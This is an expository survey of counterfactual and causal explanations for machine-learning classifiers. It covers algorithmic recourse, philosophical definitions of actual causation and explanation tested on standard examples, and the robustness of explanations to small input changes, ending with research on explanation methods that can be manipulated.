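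Suppose a lender approves 40 of every 100 applicants without a deposit and 70 of every 100 with one, and the two groups are otherwise alike. Giving everyone in the first group a deposit would raise approvals from 40 to 70. If a deposit never hurts anyone's chances, the 30 extra approvals must come from the 60 people who were refused, so the sufficiency score is 30/60 = 0.5. In general,

sufficiency = [P(approved | better value) − P(approved | worse value)] / P(refused | worse value)

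If another factor affects both the feature and the decision, LEWIS compares people who share the same value of that factor, then averages the results. If a deposit could hurt some applicants, the data give only upper and lower limits for the score. For recourse, LEWIS searches for the easiest set of changes with a sufficiency score above a chosen threshold.

The researchers tested this on artificial credit data whose equations they knew. For 1,000 refused applicants and a threshold of 0.9, every recommendation reached the threshold with the least possible effort. In a shorter paper, *Feature Attribution and Recourse via Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (2021), they report that the recommendation requiring the least effort was to improve credit history, because this also improved other features. A method that assumed the features were independent recommended several changes, including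 to savings and housing. LEWIS's scores stayed within 5% of the true ones even when the assumption that better values never make the outcome worse was moderately wrong.

These tests show that LEWIS works well when it has the right diagram. The researchers also applied it to real data on credit, income, reoffending and drug use. Nobody knows the true scores for these data, so the researchers could only compare the results with earlier studies and their own expectations.

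LEWIS can also detect influences that explanations based only on the classifier's inputs miss. In the artificial data, age and sex affected the credit score only through features such as savings. SHAP gave them scores near zero, while LEWIS's scores were close to the true ones. SHAP was right about what the classifier used, but someone checking for indirect discrimination would want to know about the influence of sex. Galhotra and colleagues mention an online shop that set prices by how close customers lived to its competitors. Lower-income customers tended to live further from the competitors and were charged more, although income was not an input.

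In *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022) compute similar scores for classifiers of face photographs. They use an image generator to change one attribute, such as baldness, along with others that tend to change with it. The generator is trained on photographs, so some of these other changes may reflect correlations rather than effects of the first.

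### When nobody knows the causal model

The main objection to these methods is that people rarely know the true causal model, as Karimi and colleagues admit. A recommendation based on a wrong model can fail. If the loan applicant saved only 10% of the raise, for example, a raise of 10,000 would bring the score to 215,000, and the lender would refuse again.

Karimi and colleagues reply that nearest-change advice makes causal assumptions too. It assumes either that the features are independent or that people can hold the others fixed without extra effort. In the loan example, it assumes that the applicant would save none of the raise. If savings can only rise with salary, that assumption is cautious, because a raise of 25,000 would be enough in any case. But if the better job were in an expensive city and savings fell by 10% of the raise, the applicant would need a raise of 50,000. The reply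 shows that leaving out the causal model doesn't make advice safe, but not how to find the right model.

*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) takes a probabilistic approach, recommending an action that is likely enough to work but not certain to. A lender who was fairly sure that the applicant would save at least 20% of a raise could recommend 12,500. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* describes two versions of this approach. One estimates the effect on the particular person and needs the full causal model. The other needs only the causal graph, but it relies on average effects, which are less accurate for an individual and would produce bad advice for an applicant who spends every raise.

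Another option is to learn the causal graph from data. *Counterfactual Explanations of Black-box Machine Learning Models using Causal Discovery* (2024) applies this idea to credit ratings. However, data alone can't always determine the graph. For example, if two features always have the same value, no number of records will show which one causes the other.

Small errors in the equations may matter less than errors in the graph. Fatemi and colleagues added random noise to the coefficients of one equation and ran BRACE three times for the same 24-year-old applicant. The recommended loan ranged from $3,572 to $3,839, and the repayment period stayed at about 33 months. This result is encouraging, but they tested only one applicant and did not vary the graph.

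All these replies reduce the causal knowledge required, but some is still needed. Causal advice is therefore reasonable where the main relations are obvious, such as the effect of salary on savings, and risky where even the direction of an effect is in doubt.

### When many people follow the advice

Advice that accounts for how the features affect one another may still fail, because the classifier can change after people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* gives the example of a company that uses a classifier to choose whom to interview for programming jobs. Good programmers tend to be active on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so the classifier favours active applicants. If the company advises rejected applicants to be more active, they can use tools that post trivial changes every day. Activity then no longer predicts skill, and once the company retrains the classifier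 on their new applications, the people who followed the advice may be rejected again.

The paper calls advice performatively valid if a retrained classifier still accepts everyone the original would have accepted, no matter how much of the new data comes from people who followed the advice. Assuming no hidden common causes, it proves that advice can be invalid only if it changes features that are effects of the real outcome, or if such features influence who gets advice and what it recommends.

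Because of the second problem, even advice to change a real cause can fail. In one example, the company interviews anyone whose chance of being qualified is at least 50%. Applicants with a degree have a 55% chance. The company rejects only people who have no degree and no GitHub activity, and the lack of activity is a sign that they don't work well on their own. If they all get degrees, this helps some of them, but only 18% will be qualified because the group was weaker to begin with. Once they make up a fifth of the training data, the chance for applicants with a degree and GitHub activity falls to about 43%, and the retrained classifier rejects all of these applicants.

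The paper proves that advice to change only causes stays valid under either of two further conditions. The first is that the unobserved influences on the outcome and its effects are redrawn before people reapply, as a patient's mood might differ on another day. Many common kinds of equation satisfy the second condition, including linear ones with added noise.

In experiments on five kinds of artificial data and one set of college admissions data, the researchers compared nearest changes, least-effort interventions and improvement-focused recourse, which aims to make the applicant more qualified. They retrained each classifier on data that came partly from people who had followed the advice, who made up a third of the sample. In the admissions data, these people's acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% for nearest changes and least-effort interventions. Acceptance rates for improvement-focused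 recourse didn't change in any setting.

The researchers deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so the first two methods always recommended changing an effect. The experiments therefore show how badly this advice can fail, but not how often real methods would give it. The problem also depends on how many people follow the advice, because the classifier may hardly change if only a few do.

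Improvement-focused recourse requires even more causal knowledge, because the causal model has to include the real outcome as well as the features. A lender would need to know what makes people repay their loans. An applicant might also become more likely to repay and still be rejected, and *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* describes how to design classifiers so that improvement leads to acceptance.

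*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) uses a causal model during training to predict how applicants will act on the advice, and searches for the classifier that will make the fewest or least serious errors on the resulting population. Its search algorithms are guaranteed to converge, but the lender still has to supply the causal model.

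## How the definitions fare on standard examples and slight variants

Causal advice works only if the causal model is right. To test the definitions themselves, philosophers and computer scientists use very short stories whose equations are given, so any strange answer must come from the definition. A good definition should agree with people's clear judgements and have verdict robustness. Halpern and Pearl think the best test of a definition is its intuitive appeal and how well it handles examples. In *Joseph Y. Halpern, Actual Causality*, a review of Halpern's 2016 book, Rosenberg and Glymour praise the book's many examples.

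### Two fires and a bottle

In the simplest story, either lightning or a dropped match is enough to burn down a forest:

fire = lightning ∨ match

The person asking for an explanation knows nothing yet, so all four combinations of lightning and match are possible.

Borner, a philosopher who has proposed an amendment to Halpern and Pearl's definition of explanation, uses a variant in which the match works only if someone has also spilled benzine:

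fire = (match ∧ benzine) ∨ lightning

This is the same Boolean function as the lender's rule, with the match in place of the job, the benzine in place of the deposit and the lightning in place of the guarantor. The listener knows that lightning struck, and that if anyone dropped a match, there was benzine too. That leaves three contexts: neither match nor benzine, benzine alone, and both.

The third story comes from Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Most people say that Suzy's throw broke the bottle and Billy's did not, although Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later. In Borner's version, the throwers hit the bottle only if they are sober:

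- Suzy hits = Suzy sober ∧ Suzy throws
- Billy hits = Billy sober ∧ Billy throws ∧ ¬Suzy hits
- bottle breaks = Suzy hits ∨ Billy hits

The listener knows that Billy was sober, and that either Billy threw or Suzy was sober and threw. Five contexts fit this:

| Context | Suzy sober | Suzy throws | Billy throws | Who hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | yes | Billy |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | Billy |
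| 3 | yes | no | yes | Billy |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | Suzy |
| 5 | yes | yes | no | Suzy |

### What the original and modified definitions return

McAreavey and Liu compare Halpern and Pearl's original definition of explanation with Halpern's modified one, using the 2015 definition of cause for both. For the first fire, the original definition gives no explanation, because it requires the outcome to occur in every context the listener considers possible, and there is no fire in one of the four.

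This result comes partly from how McAreavey and Liu set up the test. Halpern and Pearl meant the contexts to be only those still possible once the listener has seen the fire. In their own version, which has two arsonists instead of lightning and a match, they allow only the three contexts with a fire, and each arsonist is an explanation under their earlier definition of cause. With the 2015 definition and the same three contexts, the explanations are "lightning and a match", "lightning and no match", and "a match and no lightning". "Lightning" on its own is not an explanation because, when there is also a match, it is only part of a cause.

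For the benzine fire, the original definition gives four explanations, which combine lightning with a match, no match, benzine, or no benzine. Each includes something irrelevant. The pairing causes this problem too, since with the 2005 definition of cause the only explanation would be "a match". The criticism still matters because Miller's contrastive definition uses the same pairing.

The modified definition does better. It gives "lightning" and "a match" for the first fire, as most people would. For the benzine fire it gives "lightning", which the listener already knows, and "a match", which is odd because a match does nothing without benzine. The match satisfies the definition because of two things that hold in every context the listener considers possible: lightning struck, which guarantees the fire, and any match came with benzine, which makes the match part of a cause. The definition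 then leaves out the benzine as unnecessary. Borner objects that this assumes people work out every consequence of what they know, and that it confronts them with "riddles" instead of explanations.

In the bottle story, the modified definition gives ten explanations, not counting the broken bottle as an explanation of itself. Some are sensible, such as "Suzy was sober and threw". But "Billy threw and Suzy was sober" and "Billy threw and Suzy was drunk" also count. The first of these two counts because Billy's throw is a cause in context 3 and Suzy's being sober is a cause in context 4. The definition requires only that some part of the explanation helps to cause the outcome in each context, and that part can differ between contexts.

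"Billy was sober and Suzy was sober" also counts. So the definition leaves out the benzine, which the listener could deduce, but includes Billy's sobriety, which the listener already knows about. Borner mainly objects that the definition switches arbitrarily between two policies about known information.

### Borner's amendment

Borner starts from Halpern's notion of a sufficient cause, which is a minimal set of facts that includes part of an actual cause and would bring about the outcome in every context, including those the listener has ruled out. An explanation can omit part of a sufficient cause only if the listener is already certain of that part. Borner calls an explanation "potential" if the listener doesn't yet know that it is true, and "actual" if it holds in every context they consider possible.

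| Definition | Either is enough | Match needs benzine | Bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | lightning and a match; lightning and no match; lightning and benzine; lightning and no benzine | 17 answers |
| Modified | lightning; a match | lightning (known); a match | 10 answers |
| Borner's | lightning; a match | lightning (known); a match and benzine | Suzy was sober and threw; Suzy hit; Billy hit |

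McAreavey and Liu work out most of these answers, and the others follow from the definitions. Borner's answers are clearly the best for the benzine fire, and his list for the bottle is the shortest.

To someone who knows that Billy was sober, "Billy threw and Suzy was drunk" seems a good explanation of the broken bottle, but Borner's definition excludes it. A throw by a sober Billy guarantees a broken bottle whatever Suzy does, so her being drunk is superfluous. The definition also excludes "Billy threw", because Suzy might have hit the bottle first. McAreavey and Liu suggest that the absence of any explanation mentioning Billy's throw could support Halpern's view that a guarantee covering even unlikely contexts is too strong. However, limiting the guarantee to the five contexts wouldn't restore "Billy threw and Suzy was drunk". Billy's throw would still be enough without Suzy being drunk,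 so the minimality condition would have to change.

Later work has kept Halpern's version. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) and *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) both build on the modified definition.

### Adding a foil

If the listener asks why there was a fire rather than no fire in the benzine story, Miller's definition gives four answers: a match rather than no match, benzine rather than no benzine, and the reverse of each. The answer "no match rather than a match" corresponds to the "no job" answer in the lender example.

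Its first half comes from "lightning and no match". The other half must come from an explanation of why there is no fire in some imagined situation. If there were no lightning or benzine, "a match and no benzine" would be such an explanation, and the two sides differ only on the match.

McAreavey and Liu repair Miller's definition in two ways, by rebuilding it on the modified definition and on Borner's.

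| Version | Why a fire rather than none? |
|---|---|
| Miller's | match, not none; none, not a match; benzine, not none; none, not benzine |
| Built on the modified definition | match, not none; lightning, not none (known) |
| Built on Borner's | match, not none; benzine, not none; lightning, not none (known) |

In the last row, the match and the benzine appear separately because, without lightning, the absence of either would have prevented the fire.

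McAreavey and Liu then prove that both new versions, like Miller's, combine parts of an explanation of the fact with parts of an explanation of the foil and keep what differs. The theorem assumes that the fact and the foil never occur together in a context the listener considers possible. This is always true of a classifier, because it assigns each input only one class.

The recipe is convenient because any improvement to the definition of explanation also improves the contrastive definition. It also means that adding a foil can't repair a bad definition of explanation. In the benzine story, adding one makes things worse, since "lightning and no match" at least includes the lightning.

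### A guarantor for Applicant C

With a guarantor, Applicant C has the same qualifications as Applicant B, who would keep the loan after losing any one of them. A good definition ought to reflect the change.

The minimal changing sets differ before and after the change, and so do Halpern's 2015 causes, which match them here. They are {job} and {deposit} before the change, and {job, guarantor} and {deposit, guarantor} after it, so the nearest change grows from one entry to two. Under the 2005 definition, the job and the deposit remain causes, and the guarantor becomes one too. This result would not help someone who wants to know whether it is safe to quit the job, but it would suit someone who wants to give each qualification its share of the credit.

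The minimal sufficient set {job, deposit} also survives, with {guarantor} as a second one. The first set should survive, because C's job and deposit still guarantee the loan. So a changed verdict is a sign of weakness only if what the definition measures has stayed the same.

### An extra variable in the middle

The simplest model of the bottle story represents only the two throws and whether the bottle breaks, with the equation breaks = Suzy throws ∨ Billy throws. Halpern points out that Suzy and Billy are symmetrical in this model, so no definition could tell them apart. Under the 2015 definition, the cause is the two throws together. Once the model includes who hits the bottle, we can hold "Billy hits" at its actual value, 0. If Suzy then doesn't throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause by itself. Billy's throw is not part of any cause in this model.

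The contrastive definitions give the same answer with or without the extra variables, because they use only the function from inputs to outcome. This makes them very stable, but they can never match people's judgments about Suzy and Billy.

The same thing happens when an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison somebody's coffee, and a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway.

survives = no poison ∨ antidote

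This equation has the same form as the one for the first fire. Yet most people would deny that the antidote caused the victim to survive, while they count a throw or a match as a cause. Halpern solves this by adding a variable for whether the antidote neutralizes any poison. The antidote neutralized none, and if we hold that fixed, only the assassin's change of heart is a cause.

The minimal changing set is {no poison, antidote}, regardless of what happens inside the coffee cup. This set is a poor account of what saved the victim, but it identifies exactly what would have had to be different for the victim to die. Anyone deciding whether to keep the bodyguard would want to know that.

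Halpern also gives two stories whose equations are equivalent but whose causes seem different. In one, due to Wolfgang Spohn, a lever connects a lamp to either the left battery or the right one. Both batteries are in place and the lever points right, so the left battery doesn't help to light the lamp. The same truth table describes a second device, in which the right battery acts as the switch. When it is in place, the lamp lights if the left battery is in place or the lever points right. Halpern thinks it reasonable to count the left battery as a cause here. If the model contains only the inputs and the lamp, the 2015 definition and minimal changing sets both give the same answer for the two stories, either the right battery or the left battery together with the lever, which fits only the second device. Adding variables for the two routes to the lamp separates the stories.

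Halpern proves that adding variables to a model can reverse a causal verdict again and again, without end. In one example, two unrelated events, A and B, both occur. We then add a variable X, whose actual value is 1, and a rule that B doesn't occur if A and X are both 0. A is now a cause of B on the 2005 definition, because whether B occurs depends on A if we imagine that X is 0. A further variable can cancel this verdict, another can restore it, and so on, although none of these additions changes how the earlier variables are related. On the 2015 definition, A alternates between being part of a cause and not being part of one in the same series of models.

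Halpern stops the alternation by considering only imagined situations that are at least as normal as the actual one. Adding a variable can then turn a cause into a non-cause, but adding more cannot turn it back. This helps only if people can agree on what is normal.

### Different possible contexts

Suppose the listener in the benzine story also thinks that someone might have dropped a match where there was no benzine, which adds a fourth context. The explanation under the modified definition then changes from "a match" to "a match and benzine". Under Borner's definition, it is "a match and benzine" with or without this context.

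Halpern's definition is meant to depend on what the listener knows, so a change in the explanation isn't wrong in itself. A listener who was sure that there was benzine if there was a match may need to hear only about the match. But if the listener hadn't connected the two facts, the short answer would be puzzling, and the long one would be only two words longer. Borner's policy seems safer when software writes explanations for strangers.

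Halpern and Pearl describe a sharper change. Suppose it takes two arsonists to burn down the forest, and nothing else could have started the fire. Anyone who sees the fire then knows that both did it, so there is nothing left to explain. If lightning is also possible, "both arsonists dropped matches" becomes an explanation. Naming just one arsonist isn't enough, because people would still look for the accomplice. *Mathematical Explanations* gets a similar result with the modified definition. When a fire needs both lightning and a match, lightning alone doesn't explain the fire, because it doesn't guarantee one.

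The verdict can also depend on how someone describes the outcome. In an example from Jonathan Bennett, heavy rain in April prevents a forest from catching fire in May, and lightning sets it alight in June. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, the rain is a cause of the fire happening in June rather than May, but not of there being a fire. A contrastive definition with a stated foil handles this equally well, because removing the rain can change a June fire into a May fire but not into no fire.

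### Is the definition of Mothilal and colleagues less robust?

McAreavey and Liu remark in their conclusion that the definition of Mothilal and colleagues "appears less robust" on standard examples than Halpern's or Borner's. They don't show how they reached this view, but it is easy to check against the examples. In the ideal form of the definition, an explanation must guarantee the outcome and contain a complete cause wherever it is true.

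For the first fire, this excludes "lightning", because when there is also a match, lightning is only part of a cause. The explanations are "lightning and a match", "lightning and no match", and "a match and no lightning". For the benzine fire with its three contexts, the explanations are the same four as under the original definition, including the irrelevant details. For the lender's rule, if all eight kinds of applicant are possible, the only explanation true of Applicant C is "a job, a deposit and no guarantor", which is equally odd because it implies that lacking a guarantor helped.

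In the bottle example, every cause in the five contexts is a single event, so it makes no difference whether an explanation must contain a whole cause or only part of one, and the definition gives the same ten answers as Halpern's. The remark is therefore right about overdetermined outcomes but not about the bottle. Overdetermination is probably the more important case for classifiers, since several features often point to the same class. These examples support Chockler and Halpern's view that the seemingly minor change Mothilal and colleagues made to Halpern's definition has more than minor effects.

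### Whose judgement counts

All these tests rely on someone's opinion of the right answer. McAreavey and Liu mention the common criticism that research on explaining AI relies too much on researchers' intuitions, but they rely on their own when they call a result "counterintuitive". This hardly matters for "no match rather than a match", because nobody would defend that answer. It matters more for "a match" in the benzine story, where the objection depends on how much listeners can be expected to deduce, a question that experiments could settle better than philosophers can.

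Experts also disagree about some of the stories. Hall describes a model with two independent pairs of events, then replaces one variable with another that records whether two of the events agree. After the change, an event in one pair becomes a cause of an event in the other, which Hall calls "plainly silly". Halpern replies with a story that fits the new equations. A pollster learns that Edward prefers the Democrats, and separately that Betty and Edward have the same preference, so the pollster records Betty as a Democrat. It is then reasonable to call the report about Edward a cause of the record about Betty.

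Halpern's reply is convincing about this model, but it weakens the test. When a definition gives a bad result, its defender can blame the model and add or replace variables until the result is right. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, argues that matching intuitions on problem cases can't produce a consensus by itself, and notes that Judea Pearl's definition of cause already has dozens of variations. He would give more weight to the general idea, which Pearl also started from, that a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the effect.

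One could also survey more people about these examples. Halpern cites experiments suggesting that people favour causes whose absence would have made the situation more normal, which gives some support to his use of normality. But *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) observes that philosophers have been reluctant to use findings from psychology, even though psychologists have borrowed a great deal from philosophy. Most people's judgments about rocks thrown at bottles may also not be the right standard for explaining a loan decision, where the applicant has a particular use for the answer.

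The stories are still useful for finding faults, because failing an easy one is strong evidence against a definition. The original definition does this when combined with the 2015 causes. Passing all the stories is much weaker evidence for a definition, since the author may have adjusted the definition or the model to fit them.

### Stories with nothing in the middle

The two fire examples also apply to classifiers because their inputs are independent and directly determine the outcome, just as the entries on a form determine a lender's decision. In such cases, Halpern's explanations are the minimal sufficient sets when every input is possible, so the contrastive approach passes these tests too. If lightning, match and benzine are all present, the minimal sufficient sets are {lightning} and {match, benzine}. These are also Borner's answers, and finding them requires no causal model.

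The bottle example is harder to apply to classifiers. People call Suzy's throw the cause, rather than Billy's, because of what happened between the throws and the breaking, but a classifier considered only as a function has no steps between input and output. It therefore makes no sense to ask which of Applicant B's qualifications "got there first" under the lender's rule.

The distinction between a cause and a preempted backup makes sense for a program that looks for a guarantor and stops if it finds one, so the bottle story is a fair test of a definition meant for engineers, though not of one meant for applicants. For a neural network, the engineer would first have to decide which internal units correspond to "Suzy hits", and Halpern's alternating models show how much could depend on that choice.

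## Whether the explanation survives a small change in the input

A definition can handle all these stories well and still give nearly identical inputs very different explanations. Suppose a classifier takes a single number as input and outputs the foil if the number is at most −1 or at least 1. The nearest input with the foil is 1 for an instance at 0.01 and −1 for an instance at −0.01. Shifting the instance by 0.02 therefore moves the explanation by 2 and changes it from "increase the number" to "reduce the number".

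A small difference in income can also change the explanation for a loan decision. Suppose a lender approves anyone with an income of at least 40,000 or savings of at least 10,000, and measures changes in units of 10,000 for income and 5,000 for savings. Two applicants each have savings of 5,000, one unit below the threshold. The first earns 30,010, which is 0.999 units below the income threshold, so a nearest-change explanation names income. The second earns 29,990, which is 1.001 units below, so the explanation names savings.

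In both examples, the size of the recommended change hardly differs. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (Leofante and Potyka, 2023) proves that this holds for exact nearest changes under any ordinary distance. If two instances have the same class, their distances to the nearest foil can't differ by more than the distance between the instances, because either applicant could first change to match the other and then make the change recommended to the other. A small change in the input can therefore alter which change an exact nearest-change explanation recommends, but can only slightly alter its size.

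### Measuring how far the explanation moves

Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, measure instability by adding random noise to the instance and comparing the two explanations. If x_cf is the counterfactual for the original instance and x′_cf the one for the noisy copy, the instability is the expected distance between them:

E[d(x_cf, x′_cf)]

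In the interval example, suppose the noise is uniform between −0.02 and 0.02. For an instance at 0.01, a quarter of the noisy copies fall below 0 and their explanations move by 2, so the instability is 0.5. For an instance at 0.5, the instability is 0. A stricter measure, which *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* uses for feature-importance scores, is the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input among nearby points. Between 0.01 and −0.01 this ratio is 100, and it grows without limit as the two points approach 0 from opposite sides.

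Artelt and colleagues prove that if the copy is within ε of the instance, the two nearest changes are at most 2ε + 2d(x, x_cf) apart. They call this bound rather loose, but in the interval example the bound is 2.02 and the actual distance is 2.

For a classifier with two classes and a linear boundary, Artelt and colleagues can calculate the instability exactly. If the noise in each of d features is Gaussian with a variance of 1, the expected squared distance between the explanations for the original and noisy inputs is d − 1. The explanation is the nearest input with the other class, which lies straight across the boundary. Noise towards or away from the boundary therefore doesn't move the explanation, while noise in the other d − 1 directions moves it as far as it moves the input. They describe this as a "curse of dimensionality", since instability grows with the number of features.

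Linear classifiers are more robust than that description suggests. The expected squared distance between the instance and its noisy copy is d, so the explanation moves slightly less than the instance does. The recommended change, the difference between the explanation and the instance, depends only on the distance to the boundary. Its expected squared movement is 1, regardless of the number of features.

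Their experiments compared three kinds of classifier. Softmax regression computes a weighted sum of the features for each class, a decision tree applies a series of thresholds, and generalized learning vector quantization (GLVQ) assigns an input to the class of the most similar learned prototype. They also compared nearest counterfactuals with "plausible" ones, which must lie where data from the desired class are common. The table gives the median distance between the explanation for an instance and the explanation for its noisy copy, measured as the sum of absolute differences across features.

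| Classifier | Wine: nearest | Wine: plausible | Breast cancer: nearest | Breast cancer: plausible | Digits: nearest | Digits: plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 10.2 | 1.9 | 24.0 | 22.5 | 53.7 | 48.8 |
| Decision tree | 9.3 | 2.4 | 24.1 | 23.1 | 56.6 | 49.4 |
| GLVQ | 10.0 | 1.7 | 23.3 | 21.4 | 57.7 | 49.5 |

The type of classifier made little difference to the nearest counterfactuals. The three datasets have 13, 30 and 64 features, and Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 changes each feature by about 0.8 on average, so the noisy copies were typically about 10, 24 and 51 away from the originals. The nearest counterfactuals moved about as far as the instances did. This is weak evidence that nearest counterfactuals magnify small changes, partly because the noise was not small.

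The plausible counterfactuals were more stable in every case, and much more so for wine. But a program that showed every refused applicant the same typical approved applicant would have an instability of 0, so low instability doesn't guarantee a good explanation.

### Useful advice cannot always be continuous

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that the problem goes beyond any particular method. Their theorem is about attributions, which give each feature a number. LIME and SHAP produce attributions, and so does a counterfactual explanation if we subtract the instance from the counterfactual input. Fokkema and colleagues consider two requirements:

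- Recourse sensitivity: if a good enough change is within the person's reach, the attribution points in the direction of such a change. Its length doesn't matter.
- Continuity: the attribution never jumps when the instance changes by a tiny amount.

The theorem states that, for any way of measuring what counts as good enough, some continuous scoring function exists for which no attribution method meets both requirements. It makes four mild assumptions:

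- A person can move at most some distance δ.
- Whether a change is good enough depends only on the scores before and after it.
- Some change of score would satisfy a person who isn't satisfied already.
- The possible inputs include a straight line longer than δ, along which people are free to move.

The interval example shows how the proof works. Suppose the score is x² − 1, the classifier gives the foil when the score is at least 0, and people can change x by up to 1.5.

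1. From −1 to −0.5, only a decrease can reach the foil, so the attribution must be negative.
2. From 0.5 to 1, only an increase can reach it, so the attribution must be positive.
3. A continuous attribution that starts negative and ends positive must be zero somewhere in between.
4. But everyone in between can reach the foil in at least one direction, and an attribution of zero doesn't point in any direction.

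Stability depends on how far people can move. If they can move less than 1, those near 0 cannot reach the foil, so the attribution can safely pass through zero there. If they can move 2 or more, "increase it" is useful advice for everyone and never jumps, but this stability requires someone at −0.99 to move 1.99 instead of 0.01.

The theorem shows only that some classifiers are problematic. Fokkema and colleagues also prove that nearest changes under straight-line distance are continuous if the set of inputs with the desired outcome is convex (it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points). A rule that compares a weighted sum with a threshold meets this condition. The rule "income of 40,000 or savings of 10,000" doesn't, because it accepts someone with only the income and someone with only the savings but rejects someone with half of each.

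Ties between equally near answers can matter even when they are rare. In the simple case of a preferred class and no constraints, the tied inputs have zero volume, but everyone close to a tie has near neighbours who would get quite different advice, and there may be many such people. Fokkema and colleagues expect useful advice to conflict with continuity in most non-trivial models, including decision trees and neural networks. They would give priority to useful advice, which seems right for an applicant who needs the loan.

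### Giving more than one answer

The theorem assumes a single attribution, so one way to avoid this result is to return several. Leofante and Potyka analyse a program that lists every counterfactual whose distance from the input is within ε of the minimum. If two instances of the same class are less than ε/2 apart, the nearest counterfactual for each also appears in the other's list. With ε = 0.05, the lists for 0.01 and −0.01 both include 1 and −1.

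There is still a jump, but it happens elsewhere. The list includes −1 for 0.024 but not for 0.026. This jump matters less because −1 is only the second-best answer by then.

These lists can be infinitely long, and most of the entries may be almost identical, so Leofante and Potyka also wrote a program that keeps a small number of counterfactuals that differ from one another. In their experiments, it gave more stable explanations than DiCE, which also returns varied sets. For the two loan applicants, a list of two counterfactuals would be enough, one with about 10,000 more in income and the other with another 5,000 in savings.

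### Minimal changing sets near a threshold

Listing every minimal changing set gives both loan applicants the same explanation, {income} and {savings}. The interval example has only one feature, so that feature is the whole explanation for every instance. The explanations stay the same because they omit how much a feature must change and in which direction, so someone at 0.01 would learn only that the number matters.

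The list can still change abruptly when a feature crosses a threshold, even if the decision stays the same. Suppose an approved applicant has an income of 41,000. With savings of 9,999, the only minimal changing set is {income}. With one more dollar of savings, it becomes {income, savings}, because either feature alone is now enough for approval. The minimal sufficient sets change too, from {income} alone to {income} and {savings}. Between thresholds, neither list changes.

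This jump reflects a real difference, since the second applicant could lose the income and keep the loan. But it doesn't show that spending a dollar would remove this protection.

*Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) uses a distance-restricted version of these sets, defined using only inputs within a chosen distance of the instance. This rules out absurdly large changes but creates new points where a small change in the input changes the explanation. With a limit of one unit, {income} is an explanation for the refused applicant who earns 30,010 but not for the one who earns 29,990.

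### Whether a causal model helps

Halpern's causes match the minimal changing sets when features are independent, so they jump at the same thresholds. Links between features in the causal model can change where the causes jump. Suppose again that people save 30% of their income on top of any other savings. If the approved applicant has 10,000 in savings and their income falls from 41,000 to 39,000, their savings fall to 9,400 and the lender refuses. Income therefore remains a cause by itself. It stops being one only when savings reach 22,300, because the applicant would then have 10,000 left even with no income.

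Under the causal model, the smallest intervention for the two refused applicants still switches from income to savings at an income of 30,000. This is because a raise of about 10,000 brings their income to the income threshold before the extra savings reach the savings threshold. Fokkema and colleagues' theorem also applies to many, but not all, causal models.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, ask whether the same advice still works for a slightly different person. This matters if the lender's information is slightly wrong or the applicant's circumstances change before they finish acting on the advice. The paper defines similarity causally, so a small drop in income also lowers the savings that depend on it.

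They prove that the easiest action that works for a person always fails for someone arbitrarily similar to that person. The proof assumes that larger changes take more effort, that anyone who can carry out an action can also carry out part of it, and that each feature is a function of its causes plus a background term. If the easiest action worked for everyone similar, it would work for someone who started slightly further behind. A slightly smaller action would then be enough for the original person, so the first action wouldn't have been the easiest.

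In Karimi and colleagues' loan example, the recommended raise of 10,000 lifts the applicant's score just to the lender's threshold of 225,000. If the applicant's other savings were a dollar lower, the score would be 224,995 and the lender would refuse the loan. The theorem also covers, as a special case, advice that treats the features as independent, so that advice is equally fragile.

In experiments on five datasets, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues searched for the smallest change in a person's features that would make the advice fail. The changes they found ranged from about a hundredth to a millionth of a standard deviation. In one dataset, a hundredth of the standard deviation of age is about seven weeks. Advice for linear classifiers was especially fragile because the search could find the exact minimum.

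The remedy is to build a margin into the advice. If the classifier and the causal equations are linear, making the advice robust is the same as raising the lender's threshold by a fixed amount. Suppose the applicant's other savings might be up to 1,000 lower than reported. Savings count five times in the score, so the advice should aim for a score of 230,000, which requires a raise of 12,000 instead of 10,000. For neural networks, the researchers' method worked well against small uncertainties, but some of its advice failed against larger ones.

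A margin requires the applicant to make a larger change to allow for uncertainty. To take some of this burden off the applicant, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained classifiers to behave almost linearly near the data and to rely more on features that people can change. This generally let them find robust advice for more people. Accuracy fell by up to 3%, with no loss on three of the five datasets. However, a margin only keeps the advice valid and doesn't stop it from switching between income and savings.

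Much recent work also adds margins, though often to protect against changes other than those in the input. Kostrzewa et al. (2026), in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, distinguish changes in the input, changes in the model, and imperfect execution, where someone saves slightly less than the advice requires. *Structure-Aware Robust Counterfactual Explanations via Conditional Gaussian Network Classifiers* (2026) addresses imperfect execution. *ElliCE* (2026) looks for advice that works for every model in a set of about equally accurate ones. It turns the search into a convex optimization problem and guarantees a unique, stable answer, which fits Fokkema and colleagues' result about convex sets. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) finds that published scores for robustness to model changes aren't comparable when they are based on different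 kinds of change.

### Models built to exploit the instability

A dishonest lender can also exploit this instability. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained models that seemed to offer men and women equally easy ways to change a decision. But when the men's data was changed slightly, for example by half a year in age, the same explanation program found much easier ways for them. In tests on loan and crime data, the recommended changes for the favoured group became 2 to 20 times smaller, with no loss of accuracy.

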